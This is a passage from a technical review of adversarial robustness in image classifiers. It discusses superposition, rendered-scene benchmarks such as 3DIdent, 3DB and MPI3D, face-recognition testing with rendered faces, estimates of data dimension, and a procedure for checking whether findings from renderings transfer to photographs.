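Part of this trend follows from the geometry of narrow layers. If $W$ contains the class directions, the actual push is $Wu$, where $u$ is approximately the shift in the layer's activations. The implied push for an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ is $W(w_t - w_s)$. For the attack to succeed, $u$ must point at least roughly towards $w_t - w_s$. Random directions that meet this condition have an average cosine similarity with $w_t - w_s$ of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The comparison is rough because cosine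 similarity is not the same as the reported correlation, but the correlation would probably fall as the layer widened even if attacks pushed in random directions that met the condition. Calculating the correlation for such directions would provide the missing baseline.

The narrow layer also had little effect on how many attacks succeeded. The table gives results for the transformers on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity bound of 2/255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

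| Dimensions in the last layer | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that vulnerability is not just a side effect of a network's limited capacity. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, in line with accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy under attack was low at every width.

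The same numbers count against the view that superposition in the last layer makes image classifiers vulnerable. Increasing the number of dimensions from two to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from about 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose by only two points, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack fell slightly. Superposition in earlier layers could still make them vulnerable, since the experiment did not change those layers directly.

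The attack was PGD with 50 steps and five random starts, not AutoAttack. A stronger attack would lower the accuracies further, so it would not make any of these networks look robust. The more serious limitation is that all four accuracies are already so low that differences between them are hard to see. Repeating the test with a bound of 0.5/255 would be more likely to reveal an effect of the layer's width.

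Networks without a narrow layer can also use only a few dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between actual and implied pushes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that this common technique may create vulnerabilities, but the correlation measures the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed.

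They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the image, so superposition may be the main cause of vulnerability in networks with little capacity and a lesser cause in others.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their small network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs the features. The attacker adds a change to the input, with 10% of the average input's length, to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. When features are rarely active together, the network can store more of them with little interference on ordinary inputs.

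Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The main attack took only one gradient step from a slightly noisy starting point, which is weak by current standards. A second attack, calculated directly from the weights, gave a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability, so the result does not seem to depend on using a single-step attack.

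Changing sparsity also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer active output units for an attacker to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment is cleaner because it varies layer width while keeping the inputs the same, so it doesn't need this argument.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether adversarial training changes superposition. It reduced the number of features per dimension in the small networks, and in one pair of networks they compared, the average interference was half as large afterward. Many of these networks were more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, possibly because of how their features were arranged. In the three-class example, turning the third direction to (0.71, 0.71) would remove its influence on the choice between classes 1 and 2, although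 the layer would still store three classes in two dimensions.

For real images, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 models adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. The features in such a network are unknown, so they estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of candidate features and approximates each activation of a layer as a combination of a few of them. With the same number of active features, the approximation was better for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis for it.

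Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes networks discard fine detail, leaving simpler activations that any compression method would approximate better. Principal component analysis, which compresses data to its main directions of variation without using sparse features, could test this. If its error fell just as much in the robust networks, the better approximations would not be evidence about superposition in particular.

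They also found that attacked images activated more of these features than unaltered ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. This fits the idea that attackers combine many small interferences. But the autoencoders may also need more features to describe any activation unlike those they were trained on. Adding random noise that shifts the activations by the same distance would show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

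In this experiment, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness through adversarial training and measured superposition in the representation. Even a perfect measure would show only that adversarial training changes superposition, and they acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. The narrow layer in the vision transformers does manipulate superposition directly, but only in the last layer, and robust accuracy hardly changed there. The evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability is therefore strong in small artificial networks but still mostly correlational in image classifiers.

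### Testing superposition with rendered scenes

3DIdent is not well suited to closing this gap, because superposition relies on features that are absent from most images, and all ten factors are present in every 3DIdent image. An encoder with only five output dimensions would probably lose some of the factors instead of storing them all with a little interference.

A renderer can produce more suitable scenes, each with three objects drawn at random from 100 kinds. The network would learn to report which kinds are present. The experimenter could then reduce the width of the last layer from 100 dimensions to 20 without changing the images. Varying the number of objects per scene would separately control sparsity.

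Comparing pairs of classes within one network would be misleading without controlling for how alike the classes look. Stevinson and colleagues found that classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tend to have overlapping directions. An attacker might find such classes easy to confuse because they look alike, whether or not their directions overlap.

The experimenter can separate visual similarity from overlap between class directions by choosing the directions at random before training and keeping them fixed. Some similar-looking objects, such as a mug and a bucket, would then have directions at right angles, while some very different ones, such as a mug and a bicycle, would have directions that overlap. If several networks were trained with different random assignments, each pair's directions would overlap in some networks and be at right angles in others. If superposition in the last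 layer makes networks vulnerable, a smaller attack should be enough to make a network classify a mug as a bucket in the networks where their directions overlap.

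## Testing whether the results hold for photographs

An experiment with rendered mugs and buckets could show that overlapping class directions make a network easier to attack in those scenes, but a network trained on photographs might be vulnerable for other reasons. Whether the result holds for photographs depends on which features of the rendered scenes produced it and how broad the experimenter's claim is.

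### How rendered scenes differ from photographs

A 3DIdent image shows a single teapot above an empty ground, whereas photographs usually contain several objects and a background that can mislead a network. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) present software that renders an object in many settings and records where a network fails. They placed a coffee mug in 408 backgrounds and tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network recognised the mug best against skies, fields and mountains and worst in indoor and city scenes, where the background contains more edges. Background also interacted with other factors, such as zoom. The network was good at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in front of one mountain landscape. A ranking of factors measured against a plain ground, such as one that puts camera above light, might therefore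 change in a cluttered scene.

The teapot in 3DIdent has no surface pattern, so a network trained on the dataset has few fine textures to learn. If such a network proved robust, that would be weak evidence against the non-robust features explanation, because the images might contain hardly any such features. Networks trained on photographs depend heavily on texture. When Leclerc and colleagues covered eight objects with animal skins, ResNet-18's accuracy on images it had previously classified correctly fell by 90 to 95%.

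3DIdent samples its factors independently and uniformly, so a network can't learn to use one factor as a shortcut for another. In ImageNet, by contrast, coffee mugs usually contain coffee. When Leclerc and colleagues filled a rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, the network's answer stayed the same for all mixtures in only 20.7% of viewpoints. An experiment with independent factors would miss errors that come from correlated factors. It could also overstate other errors, because uniform sampling makes upside-down objects as common as upright ones.

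3DIdent's renderer is almost invertible, meaning that different settings almost always produce different images. In photographs, different scenes can look the same. For example, a small mug nearby can look just like a large one further away. Conclusions about the benefits of recovering latent factors may therefore not hold for photographs, because no encoder can recover a factor that the image doesn't determine. The split between avoidable and unavoidable vulnerability may not carry over either, because calculating it requires a renderer.

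The synthetic tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet. A network that predicts which half of its arc the spotlight is on can give only one wrong answer, while an ImageNet classifier can give 999. ResNet-18 also has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a last layer of 512 dimensions, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, as they can be for the seven classes of Causal3DIdent. Conclusions about superposition and the distance to class boundaries are therefore the least likely to hold for photographs, along with any absolute value of robust accuracy.

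### Existence, direction and size

A result from rendered scenes can support three kinds of claim about photographs. The weakest is that an effect exists, for example that a small turn of the camera can make a network misclassify an object. One confirmed example in a photograph is enough to establish this. A stronger claim is about the effect's direction, for example that light from the side makes errors more common. The strongest is about its size, such as a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy.

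The size of an effect is the least likely to carry over, because even baseline accuracy can differ greatly between renderings and photographs. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on objects that Leclerc and colleagues rendered in an easy pose on a white background, and on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Class | Renderings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
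| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.38, but without the bowl it is 0.82, so one unusual 3D model can hide a fairly consistent pattern. The size of a drop also may not transfer to photographs. A change of lighting can lower accuracy on the rendered bowl by at most 17.5 points, but it could lower accuracy on photographs of bowls by up to 84. To estimate the size of an effect, an experimenter should therefore use several 3D models per class and leave out those that the network rarely recognises in an easy pose.

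### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

The most direct check is to build the rendered scene and photograph it. Leclerc and colleagues set up a studio room, made a 3D model of it, and collected real objects that they could scan or already had 3D models of. They varied each object's position and orientation in simulation, then chose five renderings of each object that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They recreated these renderings in the room, using a phone app to match each photograph to its rendering.

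In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because the network was wrong on half of the chosen renderings, chance alone would give 50% agreement, however often it was right on the photographs. The result is therefore good evidence that errors found in simulation can occur in real scenes.

Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more accurate surface materials might help, but say a larger study would have to confirm this. With ten scenes per object, a typical agreement rate has a standard error of about 11 points, so differences between individual objects could easily be due to chance.

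The 85% agreement rate does not mean that simulation would reveal 85% of the errors in real use. As an illustration, the next table assumes that the rate is 85% for both correct and incorrect renderings, and shows what follows if errors are rarer in simulation than in this balanced sample.

| Errors among all renderings | Errors among matching photographs | Share of photographic errors also found in simulation |
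|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 29% | 59% |
| 1% | 16% | 5% |

When the network rarely fails in simulation, most of its errors on photographs come from the 15% of correctly classified renderings whose matching photographs are misclassified. This share would probably be lower for a more accurate network, but simulation is still more useful for showing that a particular failure is real than for showing that a network is safe.

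The experiment also compared separate scenes, not pairs of scenes that differ slightly. To confirm that the small camera moves CMA-Search found also cause errors in photographs, an experimenter would have to photograph both the starting scene and the scene that caused the error. If the two views differ by 2 degrees, misplacing the camera by 2 degrees could remove or reverse the effect.

### Face recognition with a planted weakness

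In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues ran a check in the opposite direction. They created a weakness by removing photographs from a training set, then tested whether they could find it using rendered faces.

They trained three networks on CASIA WebFace, a collection of face photographs. One network learned from about 491,000 photographs. Another learned from about 440,000, without the faces turned far to one side, and a third from about 449,000, without those turned far to the other. The removed faces had a yaw (the angle by which a head turns left or right) below −0.5 or above 0.5, on a scale from −1 for one full profile to 1 for the other.

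Ruiz and colleagues then rendered 25 invented people, each facing the camera and turned to the side by various angles. A good network produces similar outputs for two pictures of the same person. The table shows how much less similar each network's outputs were than those of the network trained on all photographs, measured as the area between the two networks' curves.

| Photographs removed | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
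|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw below −0.5 | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Yaw above 0.5 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Each network lost most on the side that was missing from its training photographs, so the tests with rendered faces identified the correct side. The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret, because the network trained without negative yaw also lost 4.68 on the positive side, where its training photographs were complete. An auditor who did not know which photographs were missing might have reported a gap there too. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the general loss to the smaller training sets. Training another network after removing 50,000 random photographs would show how much of the loss is due to the smaller size.

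The researchers inferred the weakness on real profile photographs from the missing training data, rather than measuring it. They also already knew which factor to examine. In a stricter test, one researcher would remove training photographs according to a secret factor, such as yaw, lighting or expression, and another would try to identify that factor using only rendered faces.

They then searched for faces that fool a network trained on the full collection. This network was 99.1% accurate on LFW, a standard test set of face photographs, and 99% accurate on random rendered faces. When a search chose 15 shape and 15 texture parameters, accuracy fell to 36%. The close match between the two averages therefore doesn't predict how many errors a search can find.

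Ruiz and colleagues did not confirm the errors found by their search on photographs, which would be difficult. The search kept each parameter within two standard deviations of the average, but a face that combines many extreme values can still be very rare. If the 30 parameters are independent and normally distributed, the sum of their squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, averages 30 and has a standard deviation of about 8. A face at the limit in every parameter would have a sum of 120, and probably nobody looks like that. Head turn and lighting are better choices for a photographic check because an experimenter can change them for any volunteer.

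Their method for mapping errors could also help choose which scenes to rebuild. It starts from one error, tests the neighbouring parameter values on a grid, and continues outward from every neighbour that also produces an error. In a test with one shape and one texture parameter, only one of four networks had such a region of errors. For a camera or a lamp, the map would show how far the experimenter can misplace it before the error disappears. A scene is worth building only if this distance is larger than the experimenter is likely to misplace the object.

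### New views of ordinary photographs

Rebuilding a scene makes the images realistic, but the scene is still simple. Madan and colleagues instead started from ImageNet photographs, which have natural backgrounds and textures. They replaced the renderer with a view-synthesis model, which takes one photograph and estimates how the scene would look from a slightly different position. The model represents the scene as a stack of flat, partly transparent layers at different depths, so nearby layers shift more than distant ones when the camera moves.

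CMA-Search chose the camera's movement along three axes. The model could not change the camera's direction, its angle of view or the lighting, so the search had far fewer options than in the rendered scenes. It still found small changes in perspective that caused errors in ResNet18 and CLIP.

This is evidence that the effect exists, but not of its direction or size. Madan and colleagues show examples but report no attack rate. They left out blurry images, which the model sometimes produced because it was not trained on ImageNet. They call the results only approximately in-distribution because they can't be sure the new views belong to the distribution of ImageNet photographs.

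A synthesised view can also contain faint errors at the edges between layers, and a search for misclassified images might favour views where these errors fool the network. Such misclassifications would be closer to the result of a pixel attack than of a change in viewpoint. Ruan and colleagues had a similar problem with their generated images, which fooled the classifier more often than video of real objects in the same poses did.

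Two controls would help to separate the causes of the errors. The experimenter could run each photograph through the view-synthesis model without moving the camera and drop any that the network then misclassifies. They could also mount a camera on a motorised track and photograph real scenes from the positions that the search selects. If the errors disappear in these photographs, the view-synthesis model probably caused them.

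### The same scenes as toy renderings, realistic renderings and photographs

MPI3D allows a graded test because it includes simple "toy" renderings, realistic renderings, and photographs. Moving from toy to realistic renderings changes the rendering quality, and moving from realistic renderings to photographs replaces the renderer with a camera and a physical robot arm.

To test a conclusion about causes, the experimenter should train separate networks on each version. A network trained on toy renderings would probably make many errors on photographs just because they differ from its training images, and these errors would hide any difference between the factors.

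The test could run as follows:

1. Choose the same training scenes in all three versions, and hold out whole combinations of factor values.
2. Train several networks on each version to estimate all seven factors, using the same architecture and the same sets of initial weights. The images are all 64 by 64 pixels, so the weights fit every version.
3. Attack one estimated factor at a time on the same held-out scenes, with the same norm and bound.
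4. Rank the factors by vulnerability in each version, and compare the rankings.

| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The ranking is the same in all three versions | The direction of the differences carries over to photographs of these scenes |
| The ranking changes between toy and realistic renderings | Surfaces, shadows or other details of the rendering affect which factor is fragile |
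| The ranking changes only between realistic renderings and photographs | The camera or the apparatus adds something that the renderer leaves out |
| The ranking is the same but the errors differ in size | Direction carries over and size does not |

If the rankings were random, the same factor would come first in all three versions only once in 49 tests. A match in first place would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rankings are not random, even without considering the other six factors.

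Camera noise is one likely reason for a difference in the last step. It makes brightness vary randomly between photographs, which can mildly train networks to resist small pixel changes. Networks trained on photographs might therefore be more robust for a reason unrelated to the scene. Adding noise of the same strength to the realistic renderings would test this.

The experimenter should also compare the pixel effects of each factor across the versions. If object colour becomes less vulnerable in the photographs and its pixel effect grows by a similar proportion, the simple linear model explains the change. If its pixel effect stays the same, the change more likely comes from what the networks learned.

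However, the MPI3D photographs still show one small object, with every factor varied independently. A result that holds for all three versions has been tested with realistic rendering, but not with clutter, shortcuts or a large number of classes.

### How many dimensions do photographs have?

Rendered scenes vary in very few ways. Salvatore and colleagues estimated a low dimension for the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class, which suggests that photographs differ from rendered scenes in this respect less than they seem to.

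To sample images that a network confidently assigns to a class, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the class's probability until it exceeded 90%. They collected up to a million of these images and used two methods to estimate the dimension of the set.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the images vary across directions in pixel space. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th main direction, it is

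$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three directions with equal variance give a value of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

The other estimator uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The number of points within a given distance grows as that distance to the power $d$, so the chance that the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first is

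$$P(r_2/r_1 > \mu) = \mu^{-d}.$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is at least 10% further away than its nearest in 83% of cases in two dimensions, but in only 15% in 20 dimensions. The estimated dimension is the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
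| Images confidently assigned to a class by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The nearest-neighbour values for the networks are lower bounds because the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Placing just two points along each of 20 dimensions takes about a million images, and in 500 dimensions it would take more than $10^{150}$. With too few samples, most points lie near the edge of the region, and the estimate comes out too low. Salvatore and colleagues found that the estimate was still rising at a million samples, but they consider the number of samples sufficient for photographs.

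#### What the high values mean

The value of 3,060 is almost exactly what pure noise would give. For $N$ images of independent random pixels in $D$ dimensions, the expected participation ratio is about $D/(1+D/N)$, which is 3,063 for $D = 3{,}072$ and a million images. The search for confident images starts from such noise, so if it changes each image only slightly, the final images will still vary in nearly every direction. The estimate shows that an ordinary network has confident images close to almost any noise image. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the whole region, because the sample may not cover it evenly.

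A test with CLIP fits this interpretation. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP matches to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" or to a meaningless string of letters. Both sets of images had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions, although no photograph could show the meaningless string.

Lower dimension was associated with higher robust accuracy among ImageNet networks, as it was among the 18 CIFAR-10 networks. This correlation doesn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness, because the networks also differ in training method, architecture and amount of data. Differences in confidence could also contribute to the correlation. On photographs they classify correctly, the robust networks typically have only 60 to 70% confidence, while ordinary networks often have at least 95%. A 90% confidence threshold therefore selects unusually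 extreme images for the robust networks. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence on photographs would show how much this affects the correlation.

Dimension alone also can't explain how many attacks succeed. Salvatore and colleagues model the confident region as an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ and show that its expected squared distance from a random image is at least about $(D-d)/6$. An attack that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3. In this model, a typical attack couldn't reach a region with fewer than about 3,050 dimensions. Yet the most robust networks, whose confident regions have about 250 dimensions, still misclassify more than a quarter of the test images under attack. The model describes average distances to confident images, but an attack only has to cross the nearest decision boundary.

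A better test would change the dimension directly. For example, an experimenter could train a network to be unsure about noise images without otherwise changing its training. If the region shrank but robust accuracy stayed at zero, the high dimension would not be what makes the network vulnerable.

#### Comparison with 3DIdent

The number of latent factors in 3DIdent is close to the estimated dimension of a CIFAR-10 class. This is encouraging for using rendered scenes to study the gap between the number of pixels and the dimension of the data, although the two numbers measure different things. The renderer received exactly ten settings, but the participation ratio of 3DIdent images need not be ten, because moving a teapot across the picture changes many pixels in turn and can spread the variance over many directions.

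Datasets with a similar count can also differ in what varies. In 3DIdent, the ten factors set the position, rotation and colour of one teapot and its surroundings. The main differences among photographs of horses include breed, pose, background and overall brightness. Both estimators can miss features that vary very little, and those may be the ones an attacker exploits.

3DIdent images are also larger than CIFAR-10 images. Each has 150,528 values, so the dimension gap is about 49 times as large. ImageNet photographs are a closer match, since Salvatore and colleagues estimate a participation ratio of about 20 for ImageNet classes at the same resolution as 3DIdent.

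3DIdent could still help check the estimators, because its true dimension is known. The nearest-neighbour method should give a value close to ten on 3DIdent's 250,000 training images. A much lower value would suggest that the method also underestimates the dimension of photographs, and a higher one might indicate rendering noise.

### A procedure for testing transfer

Suppose that moving the lamp from above an object to its side lowers robust accuracy by 10 percentage points in renderings. The following steps would test whether this also happens in photographs.

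1. **Write down the prediction before taking any photographs.** It should state whether the claim concerns existence, direction or size, and name the networks, the norm, the attack bound and the scenes. For example: "With an L-infinity bound of 1/255, robust accuracy is at least 5 points lower with the lamp at the side."
2. **Name the result that would refute it.** Here, this could be a 95% confidence interval for the drop that lies entirely below 5 points. An interval from −2 to 12 would neither confirm nor refute the prediction.
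3. **Repeat the manipulation in more realistic renderings.** Add textures, then a natural background, then other objects, and measure the effect after each addition. If it disappears when the textures appear, plain surfaces were probably responsible for the original result.
4. **Repeat it with real objects.** Photograph each object under both lamp positions with the camera fixed. Check that the move changes the pixels about as much as it did in the renderings, since a weak lamp in a bright room might change very little.
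5. **Run the same attack on every pair** and report all the results, including those from stages where the effect disappeared.

The test needs enough photographs to be able to refute the prediction. Suppose the attack succeeds under only one of the two lamp positions in 20% of pairs. If the lamp's position has no effect, the experimenter needs about 630 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 5 points. With 100 pairs, the confidence interval would extend about 9 points either way, so even a measured drop of zero would not refute the prediction.

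A claim that something exists needs a different rule, because failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists. The experimenter can instead predict how often errors on rendered images will reappear when those images are recreated as photographs. If none of 100 errors reappears, the true rate is probably below 3%, which would refute a prediction of at least 10%.
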